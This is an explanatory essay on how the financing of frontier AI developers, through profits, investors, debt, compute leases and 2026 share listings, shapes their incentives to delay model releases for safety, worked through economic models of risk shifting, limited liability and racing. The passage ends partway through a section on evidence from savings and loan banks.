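# How financing structure shapes frontier AI developers' willingness to slow down for safety

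## Who pays for frontier AI, and what would slowing down mean?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, the AI division of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and several firms in China. Their main expense is computing power, or "compute", which means data centres, the specialised chips inside them and the electricity to run both. Developers often commit to paying for compute years before they know what their models will earn. Some pay for it with profits from an older business, such as web search. Others depend on private investors, customers, lenders or, since 2026, very large sales of shares to the public.

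Slowing down means delaying or reducing the training, internal use or release of more capable models for safety reasons, whether a company acts alone or with its rivals. The question is whether a company's financing affects its willingness to do so.

Calls for a pause go back at least to 2023, but the question became pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies had to slow how fast they improve their models. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both backed the idea. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at the time, while Altman called a listing of OpenAI "ill-advised" for now. Two months later Anthropic raised a record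 $81.3 billion from the public, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Karpf (2026) was sceptical of the timing, observing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company calling for restraint was the one winning the race. Gil Luria, a stock analyst quoted by Randall, doubted that investors had much to fear, since nobody had promised to stop buying compute or training models. Luria had a point, because "slowing down" can mean several things, and a company can do only those that cost it little money.

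### Four ways to slow down

A developer that holds back a finished model has already paid to train it, so it gives up sales and perhaps some customers who leave for a better product. If its engineers keep using the model internally, development continues. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the automated filters that catch misuse, and some launches were delayed, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, which partly limits this internal use.

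Delaying or pausing a training run loses a developer few sales at first, because the product is still months away. The developer still pays rent on the chips, but it can often use them for other work, such as serving customers. The main loss is ground to competitors. For its next generation of models, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, from November to January. "A six-week delay is very substantial," Amodei wrote, in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Constantin reports. Stopping a run already under way would be a harder test of a developer's willingness to slow down, because chips and staff would already be assigned to it.

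The way of slowing down that customers are least likely to notice is to limit the use of new models in the company's own research. Anthropic now waits two weeks after training each new frontier model before using it to work on its successors, according to Constantin. This slows research, but probably not by much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reports. If two weeks without any AI help halved the pace of research, the company would fall about seven days behind. Anthropic's staff can still use older models, so the real delay should be smaller. A much longer limit would be more serious for the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus (the document a company files before it sells shares to the public) that using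 AI to build better AI is the core of its business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

Joining an industry-wide slowdown is the largest of the four acts, but it may be the easiest for a single developer to bear because participants don't lose ground to one another. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. However, competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so some forms of coordination need government support. Companies outside the agreement, for instance in China, can also keep going. A common slowdown could also hurt firms that don't train models but have borrowed to build data centres for those that do. According to Randall, AI-related shares fell around the world on the first trading day after the September essay because of worries about such knock-on effects.

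None of these amounts to stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full halt infeasible and undesirable. In October, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but do the rest only if the whole industry did. Anthropic went further a month later by announcing delays, though a six-week wait is only a small departure from that reading.

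### The financial terms

Equity means ownership shares. Shareholders receive whatever is left after the company has paid its debts, which may be a great deal or nothing. Debt is money the company must repay on fixed dates, with interest, however well or badly it does. Companies often combine the two in a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares under conditions agreed in advance. Such notes can make accounts misleading. Anthropic recorded a loss of about $80 billion in its prospectus, mostly, as Mowshowitz explains, because it owed shares to its noteholders and accounting rules count a rise in the value of those shares as a loss. That part of the loss involved no cash payment, and Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026.

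A loan usually comes with covenants, which are promises that give the lender extra rights if the borrower breaks them, such as the right to demand early repayment. A borrower might promise to keep its cash above some floor. Delay can then put the company in breach before it has missed a payment. Investors sometimes attach similar conditions to money they have not yet handed over. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

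A lease is a contract to pay for the use of something another party owns, which for AI developers means chips and data centres. Many compute contracts are also take-or-pay commitments, under which the customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. To a company considering a delay, such a contract feels much like debt, because the payments would still be due.

Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after its running costs and investment. It can be negative even in a very profitable company. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent, took in $42.3 billion of cash from its operations and spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, so its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. It reported a profit of $26.2 billion that quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The two figures differ largely because accountants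 spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is used, while free cash flow counts the money when it is spent.

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much harm their company does. A hypothetical case shows how this rule combines with the order in which creditors are paid. Suppose a developer fails owing $50 million to a lender who holds its chips as collateral, $20 million to bondholders with no collateral, and $30 million to people a court has awarded damages for harm its model did. The chips sell for $40 million and everything else for $30 million.

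The lender with collateral takes the $40 million from the chips and claims the missing $10 million alongside the bondholders and the injured people. Together they claim $60 million, but only $30 million of assets remain, so each collects 50 cents per dollar claimed (leaving aside legal fees, wages and taxes, which are paid first). The lender ends with $45 million of the $50 million it was owed, the bondholders with $10 million of $20 million, and the injured people with $15 million of $30 million. Shareholders get nothing, but they don't have to cover the $15 million that the injured people never receive.

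### Who pays whom, as of December 2026

The table covers seven developers and two compute builders, which are firms that build or rent out data centres and chips for developers to use. Alibaba represents a varied group of Chinese developers.

| Company | Main source of money | Kind of fixed obligation | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Profits from advertising and cloud services, topped up with bonds and new shares | Bonds; long-term purchase and lease commitments | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with extra votes |
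| Meta | Advertising profits, plus bonds | Bonds; data-centre leases | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
| Microsoft | Profits from software and cloud services | Data-centre leases; bonds | A board that dispersed shareholders elect, one vote per share |
| OpenAI | Private investors and customers | Long-term compute contracts | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board |
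| Anthropic | Customers, private investors and, since November 2026, public shareholders | Compute leases; notes | A trust that elects most of the board, alongside the founders |
| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | SpaceX's other businesses and its share sales | Debt; equipment leases | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Profits from online retail and cloud services | Bonds, some of them convertible | The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers that nominates most directors |
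| Oracle | Software and cloud customers, plus heavy borrowing | Bonds; data-centre leases | A board, with founder Larry Ellison by far the largest shareholder |
| CoreWeave | Rent from developers on multi-year contracts, plus borrowing | Loans against chips and customer contracts; data-centre leases | Founders, through shares with extra votes |

The last column follows the first much less closely than one might expect. At Anthropic the gap is deliberate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. It also states that a company owned by the founders casts 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and that the shares held by strategic business partners mostly carry no votes. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law weigh a stated public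 purpose along with shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) rates that duty as more important than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, but this ranking is debatable because the foundation appoints OpenAI's board.

People who write about the industry tend to sort its companies into cash-rich incumbents, venture-funded challengers and debt-financed builders. These categories made reasonable sense a few years ago, but they now overlap.

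Anthropic began as a clear example of a challenger. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus and still had about $131 billion on hand, and the listing added to that. Few incumbents hold so much. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also signed for future compute and infrastructure leases worth $417 billion, which puts its obligations on the scale of a builder's.

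Alphabet has moved the other way, raising outside money even though its older business is healthy. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue from search and related services rose 12% to $63.35 billion and that cloud revenue doubled from a year earlier. In the same quarter, the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares to help pay for its building programme. It issued about $81 billion of notes in dollars and other currencies in the first nine months of the year, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports that Alphabet's filing also lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031.

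Much of the borrowing behind a developer never appears as its own debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans for Anthropic's expansion, all of it in other companies' names. The largest piece is borrowed by a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for one transaction. The vehicle borrows from investors, buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the loans. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into service, provides a backstop by promising to cover part of the lenders' loss if Anthropic stops paying. Google gives similar support for the rent on the data centres. Anthropic therefore owes rent instead of the principal and interest a conventional builder would owe, but the lenders still depend on its payments.

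Google competes with Anthropic, but it also supplies Anthropic's chips and backs some of its landlords' loans. Its parent company, Alphabet, owns shares in both Anthropic and SpaceX, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report on its results, *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). A long delay at Anthropic would help Google as a rival but cost it money as a shareholder, and in a bad enough case could leave it paying rent on data centres. SpaceX has a milder conflict of the same kind, since it rents a data centre in Memphis to Anthropic.

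### Able to wait and willing to wait

If the labels no longer distinguish companies well, it is more useful to ask whether a company can afford to wait and whether the people who control it want to.

A developer's ability to wait depends largely on whether its cash in hand and cash coming in cover the payments it must make either way, and on whether a delay would breach a covenant or cut off promised funds. An outsider can estimate much of this from published accounts. The developer's willingness to wait is harder to observe. It depends on who has the deciding votes, what they stand to gain or lose, how likely they think a disaster is, and how much of the damage would fall on others.

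Anthropic's listing may have strengthened the company's position but weakened its resolve to act rightly. Amodei said on the day that the money had strengthened both. The stronger position is hard to dispute. But the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will then have reason to press the company. Employees also have a stake, since they hold an estimated $232 billion of shares between them. Tallarita describes an incentive, and a few weeks of trading can't show whether people will act on it.

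Competition makes it harder to tell how much financing influenced any single decision. Amodei has recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times took the gap as a sign of the pressure on developers, who have to weigh safety against investors' demand for new models. That may be right, but a company with no outside investors might also accept a 90-day wait under a rule that binds everyone and refuse to wait that long on its own, because its rivals would use the time to pull ahead.

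A developer may release on schedule because it is short of money, because the people who control it do not want to wait, or because it fears being the only one to stop. Each of these reasons needs a different remedy. Longer loans and more flexible leases help a company that cannot afford a delay, but they do not sway owners who have the money to wait and would rather not.

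## Why would the source of money change how much risk a company takes?

The source of money can change how much risk a company takes because the people who run the company keep making decisions after the money comes in, and they have reason to look at their own share of the outcome rather than the total. Jensen and Meckling made this argument in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (1976). They were disputing an assumption behind a 1958 proof by the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller, that how a company raises money doesn't affect what it does afterwards. The proof showed that, under this assumption and leaving aside taxes and the costs of bankruptcy, a company is worth the same whether it sells shares or borrows.

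### Gambling with a lender's money

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and can either release it now or spend some months testing it first. Releasing now yields 100 (in, say, billions of dollars) with probability 0.75. Otherwise, the model fails so badly that the company is worthless. Waiting yields 80 for certain, because testing removes the danger but some customers go elsewhere in the meantime. Assume for now that a failure hurts nobody outside the company.

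Releasing is worth 75 on average and waiting is worth 80, so an owner without debts waits.

Now suppose the owner owes a lender 70. If the release succeeds, the owner repays the 70 and keeps 30. If it fails, the owner gets nothing, but limited liability means the owner doesn't have to repay the 70 from other assets. Releasing therefore earns the owner 0.75 × 30, or 22.5, on average. Waiting leaves the owner only 10, so the owner releases.

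| | Release now (average) | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's share | 22.5 | 10 |
| Lender's share | 52.5 | 70 |
| Total | 75 | 80 |

The owner still prefers the gamble because it raises the owner's expected payoff by 12.5, even though it lowers the lender's by 17.5, for a combined expected loss of 5.

The owner does better by releasing than by waiting only if the debt, D, is more than 20. Waiting leaves the owner with 80 − D, while releasing leaves an average of 0.75 × (100 − D), or 75 − 0.75D, which is larger when D > 20. Each extra unit of debt costs a waiting owner a full unit but costs a releasing owner only three quarters of a unit on average, because the debt goes unpaid one time in four.

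Economists call this incentive risk shifting, and Jensen and Meckling gave the classic account of it. They compare the owner to someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose very little of their own. They also describe shares in an indebted company as a kind of option, because shareholders can "buy" the company back from its lenders by repaying the debt, or walk away if it isn't worth the price. Options gain value when outcomes are more spread out, so shareholders gain from risk even when the company as a whole doesn't.

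Ignoring interest, a lender who expects the owner to release will lend only 52.5 against a promise to repay 70. The owner then gets 52.5 from the loan and 22.5 from the gamble, or 75 in all. An owner who could convincingly promise to wait would get 70 from the loan and 10 from waiting, or 80 in all. The owner therefore loses 5 by being unable to make that promise and, before borrowing, would pay up to that amount for a way to commit to waiting. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, likens loan covenants to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast before they reach the Sirens.

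Such a promise is easiest to write when both sides know what the temptation will be. But frontier developers sign contracts for computing power years ahead, before anyone knows which model will need a delay or how long it should last. If the 70 is rent for data centres under a take-or-pay contract, the owner's possible gains and losses are the same, and the landlord takes the lender's position.

The effect also depends on how large the debt is compared with the business. Alphabet has borrowed heavily in 2026, but its operations bring in so much cash that its bonds alone probably keep its debt well below its equivalent of 20. CoreWeave is more likely to be heavily indebted for its size, but it builds compute and has no model release of its own to delay. Risk shifting at such a company affects safety mainly through how much capacity it builds and how hard it presses its tenants to pay.

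### Harm that nobody in the company pays for

Now suppose a failed release also does 200 in damage to people outside the company, who receive no compensation. For society, releasing is worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 200, or 25, while waiting is still worth 80. The debt-free owner leaves the 200 out of the calculation and still waits, but only because 80 is more than 75.

If the value of waiting falls to 70, perhaps because rivals would take more customers during the delay, society should still wait, since 70 is far more than 25. But the owner compares 70 with 75 and releases, even though the company has no debt.

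In this version, the owner's indifference to outsiders leads to a choice that wastes 45, compared with the 5 wasted through risk shifting in the first version. Replacing every loan with equity would eliminate the risk shifting but not the indifference to outsiders. A rule such as a profit cap would instead limit the owner's gain from success.

The usual legal answer is to make companies pay for the harm they do. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained why this fails when the harm is larger than the company's assets. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability just like one that causes $30,000, because they can lose at most $30,000 either way. Shavell's industrial example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and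 may then spend too little on running it safely.

The second effect has a simple mathematical form. Let x be the cost of the care a company takes, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm an accident does. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A company that is liable for all the harm it causes, but has assets of only y, instead minimises x + p(x)y, assuming it cares only about averages. When y is less than L, the company takes too little care, and if y is small enough, it takes none.

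Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) later examined that choice. When care costs money, the owner bears less than its full cost, because part of that money would otherwise have gone to victims after an accident. This partly offsets the judgment-proof problem. AI developers pay for the staff time and computing power that safety testing uses, so the offset probably applies to them to some extent.

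Liability can still work well when a company has only moderate assets. In the earlier example, the owner would get 70 from waiting. Suppose the company also has other assets worth A that a court could seize after a failure. If courts always awarded full damages, releasing would be worth 75 − 0.25A to the owner, for any A up to 200. The owner would wait once A was more than 20, which is only a tenth of the possible harm. But this threshold is sensitive to the value of waiting and to how often victims can prove their case. If waiting were worth only 40, the company would need assets of more than 140 before the owner would wait. If waiting were worth 70 but victims could prove their case only one time in ten, the expected payment would be 0.025A, and even the owner of a company able to pay the full 200 would be indifferent between releasing and waiting.

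Borrowing makes this worse because the owners have less to lose when some of the company's assets are owed to lenders. A rich company has more reason to avoid causing harm than a poor one, even if both can afford a delay. A lawsuit that would bankrupt a small developer could cost the shareholders of Alphabet or Microsoft much more, because their companies have more assets to lose. But a large enough catastrophe would cause more damage than any company could pay for.

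Shavell considered several remedies. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing. This gives a stronger incentive than making it pay for every accident, because proper care eliminates its liability instead of only making it less likely. But a court must be able to decide what proper care would have been. Compulsory insurance makes the company face the expected harm through its premiums, but may make it less careful if insurers can't observe how careful it is. Requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets gives them more to lose, but it can also shut out poorer companies that ought to be allowed to operate, as Shavell (2005) noted in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Direct safety regulation doesn't depend on what a company owns, but the regulator has to know what to require.

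### Safety work that mainly benefits the lender

Debt can also discourage a company from spending on safety after it has decided to release. The owner with a debt of 70 in the earlier example has chosen to release, and engineers propose extra safety work that would cost 10 and raise the chance of success from 75% to 90% without delaying the release.

The work raises the expected value of the business by 0.15 × 100, or 15, so it is worth its cost of 10 even without counting the harm to outsiders. But the lender receives 10.5 of the gain and the owner only 4.5. If the owner has to pay the 10, either directly or through a smaller dividend, the owner refuses. A debt-free owner would receive all 15 and agree. The work also removes 0.15 × 200, or 30, of expected harm to outsiders, so its total value to society is 45.

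Myers argued in a 1977 article on debt overhang that the larger a company's debts, the less its owners gain from spending that the company could choose to cut. For Myers, this spending includes maintenance, research, staff training and other variable costs, as well as new factories. Frontier safety research fits the description well, since much of it has no fixed deadline and customers rarely see it.

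The argument applies more strongly to safety than to most other spending. In Myers' mathematics, an investment that reduces a company's risk benefits lenders both by making the business worth more and by making their loan more likely to be repaid. This increases the transfer from owners to lenders, so owners are more likely to turn the investment down. Risky expansion can have the opposite effect, so an indebted owner may be willing to pay for a larger training run but not for a better safety test.

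Myers gives several reasons why it is hard for the lender to insist on the safety work. Limited liability means nobody can force shareholders to put in new money. A contract could require "all worthwhile investments", but only the managers know which ones are worthwhile, and they have an incentive to sound pessimistic. The two sides could also renegotiate when the problem comes up. In the example, the lender could contribute 7 of the 10, leaving the owner to pay 3 for a gain of 4.5, and both would be better off. But the lender would first have to believe the engineers' figures, and lenders tend to distrust companies in financial trouble.

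Shorter loans help in theory, because debt that matures before a decision can't distort it. But they also force the company to find new lenders more often, perhaps during the delay it is considering. A ban on dividends works somewhat better against debt overhang, since owners who can't take cash out have less reason to withhold it from the business, but it doesn't stop them from choosing the riskier of two projects.

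Myers predicts, somewhat reassuringly, that companies whose value lies mostly in future opportunities will borrow less than companies with solid assets in place, because their debts would do more damage. This is consistent with OpenAI and Anthropic raising most of their early money as equity, though Anthropic's lease commitments fit the prediction less well.

### How rivals change the calculation

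The discussion so far has left out competitors. Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, modelled two competing companies that choose how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before they know how strong demand will be. They found that debt normally makes a company compete harder.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a second data centre, which would add 30 to profits if demand is strong and lose 40 if demand is weak. With even odds, the average result is a loss of 5, so a debt-free owner doesn't build. Now give the company so much debt that weak demand would bankrupt it with or without the second data centre. The lender would then bear the loss of 40, so the owner builds for the chance of gaining 30. Brander and Lewis compare this to a football team that is losing late in the game and takes chances it would normally avoid.

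If both companies borrow heavily, both produce too much, and their shareholders suffer what the paper calls a "magnified version" of the prisoner's dilemma. The shareholders might do better if lenders ran both companies, because lenders prefer lower output. But neither company would hand over control alone, because its rival would take advantage.

Debt makes companies more aggressive only if extra output is worth most when business is good. If an aggressive move is profitable mainly in bad times, debt makes companies less aggressive. Brander and Lewis suggest that advertising may work this way in some markets, because a firm with strong demand has little need for it. Building computing capacity seems to be worth most when business is good, so debt would encourage it. Rushing out a model is harder to classify, because a developer that is losing customers may gain much more from it than one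 whose current product is popular.

Later theory hasn't settled the matter. Brander and Lewis (1988), in *Bankruptcy cost and the theory of oligopoly*, added the costs of going bankrupt to their model. When those costs are fixed, more debt still means more output, but when they are proportional, output first falls with debt and then rises. In *Product Market Competition and Optimal Debt Contracts*, lenders know less than borrowers and design loans accordingly. The cost of finance then outweighs the original effect, and debt makes companies less aggressive. Povel and Raith (2004) list published models in which debt makes companies more aggressive, others in which it makes them less so, and one in which it can have either effect.

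A company without debt may still depend on investors for its next round of money. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) starts from the fact that investors can discipline managers by threatening to stop funding a company that performs badly. This threat also gives rivals a reason to make the company perform badly, for instance by cutting their prices. If they succeed, its investors stop funding it and it leaves the market. A rival with "deep pockets", or plenty of its own money, can outlast the dependent company in such a fight.

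To outsiders, a safety delay can look much like bad performance, because revenue falls short and a competitor's product gets ahead. In the first version of the example, a debt-free owner gets 80 from waiting and an average of 75 from releasing. If there is a chance r that investors take the delay badly and withdraw, forcing the company to sell itself for 40, waiting is worth an average of 80 − 40r. The owner then releases if r is above one in eight, even with no debt and no wish to gamble. Bolton and Scharfstein's remedy is to make the funding less conditional, but that gives investors less control over managers who really are performing badly.

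The source of money may matter much less if the company expects its rivals to release anyway. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each with a reason to skimp on safety to win. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can each raise the danger.

To see why, suppose in the worked example that waiting is worth 80 if a rival also waits but 60 if the rival releases first, while releasing is still worth 75 on average. A debt-free owner who thinks the rival will wait with probability q values waiting at 60 + 20q, and so waits only if q is above 0.75. Now suppose there are several rivals, each of which independently waits with probability 0.9, and that a release by any one of them reduces the value of waiting to 60. The probability that all of them wait is 0.81 with two rivals, so the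 owner waits, but about 0.73 with three, so the owner releases.

Debt makes this worse. An owner with a debt of 10 has to be at least 87.5% sure that a single rival will wait, and one with a debt of 20 has to be completely sure. A heavily indebted rival can therefore lead even a debt-free company to release. If one owner owes 70, its competitors can predict that it will release, and a debt-free competitor then prefers releasing (75) to waiting alone (60). In Brander and Lewis' standard case, by contrast, a company cuts its output when its rival takes on debt. Which case describes AI better depends on whether a rival's haste makes a company's own haste more or less valuable.

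Two debt-free owners would need only an agreement to wait, because each would get 80 and have no reason to cheat. Someone would have to enforce the agreement on the owner who owes 70, because that owner gets 10 from waiting and 22.5 from releasing, even when everybody else waits.

More surprisingly, *Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger can grow as teams learn more about one another. This is in tension with the idea that developers could reassure each other by being open. In the worked example, however, reliable news that a rival will wait helps, so the effect of information probably depends a good deal on whether it is about a rival's intentions or about how close the rival is to winning.

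Competition between developers seriously challenges the idea that financing matters much, because it can make companies rush even without lenders or impatient investors. It also weakens the moral case for waiting. If a rival's model would cause the same disaster, a company that holds back loses customers and may protect nobody. But if each release carries its own separate risk, waiting still removes one of those risks.

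### When managers have money to spare

A company that funds itself from profits has little debt, needs nobody's permission and can outlast its rivals. By the arguments so far, it should be the safest of all, but Jensen gave a reason for doubt in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). Managers like their companies to grow because growth brings them power, higher pay and posts to promote their staff into. If they have more cash than they can invest well, they tend to invest it badly instead of returning it to shareholders. Paying for projects out of profits also spares them the scrutiny they would face if they had to ask outsiders for money.

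Jensen's main evidence came from the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which left oil companies with large amounts of cash just as falling consumption meant the industry needed to shrink. But the companies kept exploring. Estimates of what 30 large firms got back from each dollar they spent on exploration and development in the early 1980s ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about, with Mobil going into retailing and Exxon into office equipment.

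The large technology companies could be doing the same with data centres, but we can't tell directly from their accounts. Jensen uses "free cash flow" to mean the cash left after a company has funded every project worth doing, while the usual measure subtracts all investment, good or bad. Alphabet's negative figure for the third quarter of 2026 would be the same whether its data centres prove to be excellent investments or as wasteful as Exxon's investment in typewriters. The comparison with oil is also limited because demand for AI is growing.

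Managers who overspend aren't necessarily reckless, because the effect of spare cash on safety depends on how they use the freedom it gives them. Suppose a manager at a debt-free company enjoys launching products and values a release at an extra 10. In the first version of the example, this manager releases (75 + 10 against 80), although the shareholders would rather wait. In the second version, where waiting is worth 70, a manager who cares about public safety and values waiting at an extra 10 will wait, although the shareholders would rather release. Jensen would call both decisions failures of control, but the second is a good outcome for people outside the company.

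Jensen's solution was debt, because interest payments leave managers with less cash to spend. He accepted that too much debt creates the problems Jensen and Meckling described. He also thought debt was less important for fast-growing companies that regularly have to raise money, because investors judge them each time. Most frontier developers fit that description, but their investors will judge whether a plan makes money, and can see a manager's costly caution as just more waste.

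### What makes companies more cautious

The indebted owner in the example behaves badly partly because nobody stops them, but real lenders try to. With a debt of 70, the lender gets 70 if the owner waits and 52.5 on average if the owner releases, so the lender prefers to wait. The lender prefers this even when waiting is worth only 70 and the company as a whole would gain more by releasing. A lender with control would then wait, and society would be much better off.

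The lender doesn't need control if the two sides can bargain. In the first version, the lender could offer to cancel 15 of the debt in return for a promise to wait. The owner would get 25 instead of 22.5, and the lender 55 instead of 52.5. Any reduction between 12.5 and 17.5 would leave both better off. The obstacles are mistrust, poor information and promises that are hard to check, as Myers described. Lenders can also write limits into the loan from the start. Jensen and Meckling mention limits on dividends and further borrowing as common examples, but they think complete protection would need rules so detailed that the lenders would almost have to run the company themselves.

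Lenders' caution has two weaknesses as a protection for the public. First, a delay can also threaten repayment. If the 70 falls due before the tested model earns anything, a lender may well press for an early release. Second, a lender has no reason to be cautious if its money is safe either way. Collateral that keeps its value after a failure, or a backstop such as the one Broadcom provides for Anthropic's chip financing, moves the risk to somebody else. A guarantor then has reason to be cautious, but may also profit from rapid growth.

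Managers have their own reasons to avoid disaster because they have only one job, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies. Jensen and Meckling point out that if bankruptcy lets lenders dismiss the managers, those managers may avoid gambles that shareholders would welcome, especially if their skills are tied to the company or they would struggle to find similar work. The leaders of a frontier developer could probably find new work quickly, so the fear of dismissal restrains them less. That fear can also push managers to release a model if delaying it threatens to bankrupt the company.

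Customers also put some pressure on a company to limit its risks. Jensen and Meckling used the computer industry of the 1970s as their example, because buyers relied on the manufacturer for maintenance and new software and so needed it to survive. Businesses that build their products on a developer's models are in a similar position. If they think the developer might collapse, they will hesitate to sign up, which gives its owners a reason to keep it financially sound.

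The strongest restraint on risk may be the profits a business can expect in later years if it survives, which economists who study banks call franchise value. Suppose the developer in the example has future business worth F to its owner, all of which disappears if the release fails. With debt D, the owner now compares 0.75 × (100 − D + F) from releasing with 80 − D + F from waiting, and waits if F is greater than D − 20. An owner who owes 70 will wait if F is greater than 50. The debt-free owner who could get only 70 from waiting, and who ignored all the harm to outsiders, will wait if F is greater than 20.

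A profitable company may be careful even if it doesn't care about the public, as long as a failure that harmed the public would also ruin the company. It would not have the same reason to prevent failures that hurt outsiders but left the business intact.

The effect of franchise value also depends on how much of it the company would lose by waiting. In the earlier version where waiting itself is worth 80, a debt-free owner with a future worth 100 gets 0.75 × 200, or 150, from releasing. Waiting is worth 180 if the owner keeps all of that future business, but less than 150 if rivals permanently take more than 30% of it, in which case the owner releases. A valuable position is therefore a reason for patience in a slow-moving industry but can be a reason to hurry in a close race. We can't tell from theory alone how much of its future business a developer would lose by delaying a few months.

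### What the theories predict

Most developers draw on several sources of money at once, so they belong in more than one row of the table. The table's predictions are about incentives, and some of them can be tested against the record of banks, airlines and other industries.

| Main source of money | Reasons to expect waiting | Reasons to expect release | Where the theories conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
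| Profits from an older business | Cash to cover a delay; a valuable business to lose; assets that courts could take | Managers may overspend on growth, with little outside scrutiny | Spare cash frees managers to be careful as well as to overbuild |
| Private investors | No fixed repayments, so little risk shifting | Investors may stop funding a company whose delay looks like failure | Conditional funding restrains poor managers but also punishes delay |
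| Customers | Future sales depend on survival and trust | Customers may leave for a rival's newer model | Franchise value rewards patience in a slow market and speed in a close race |
| Lenders and landlords | Lenders dislike gambles; managers fear bankruptcy | Risk shifting; debt overhang; payments that fall due during a delay | Models disagree on whether debt makes companies compete harder |
| Public shareholders | No fixed repayments; a large share sale can build up reserves | Limited liability leaves very large harms to outsiders; investors judge profits | Scrutiny can curb wasteful growth and costly caution alike |
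| Any source, if a rival is likely to release anyway | Waiting still helps if each release carries its own separate risk | Waiting loses ground and may not prevent the harm | The race argument predicts small differences between financing types; the other theories predict larger ones |

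## Did financing change safety in banks, airlines, factories, nuclear plants and nursing homes?

Banks, airlines, factories, nuclear plants and nursing homes have operated for decades with different kinds of owner and different amounts of debt, and governments have recorded their failures, accidents and deaths. Economists who have studied those records usually find that a company's finances affect safety. Most of the measured effects are between 5% and 15%, but some are the opposite of what critics of profit-seeking owners expected.

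Financing's effects on safety are hard to measure because nobody assigns debts or owners to companies at random. A badly managed airline may lose money and also have more accidents, even if the losses don't cause the accidents. Researchers can compare a company with itself in better and worse years, which removes the influence of anything about it that stays the same. They can also find an event that affected some companies and not others, and compare how much each group changed. This second method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

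### Banks whose owners had less to lose

American savings and loans, or thrifts, take deposits and lend mainly for housing. Some are mutuals, which belong to their depositors, and others belong to shareholders. At a mutual, the depositors also hold the claim on any profit, so a gamble puts their own money at risk. At other thrifts, shareholders keep the gains from a gamble, while the depositors or the government fund that insures them bear most of a large loss. Comparing the two types is therefore a fairly direct test of risk shifting.

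Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that profits varied more at thrifts with shareholders than at mutuals between 1982 and 1988. After mutuals converted to shareholder ownership, they also invested more in risky assets and their profits became more variable. The main weakness is that thrifts chose whether to convert, so managers who already wanted to take more risk may have converted for that reason. Not every comparison of thrifts before and after conversion finds a change.

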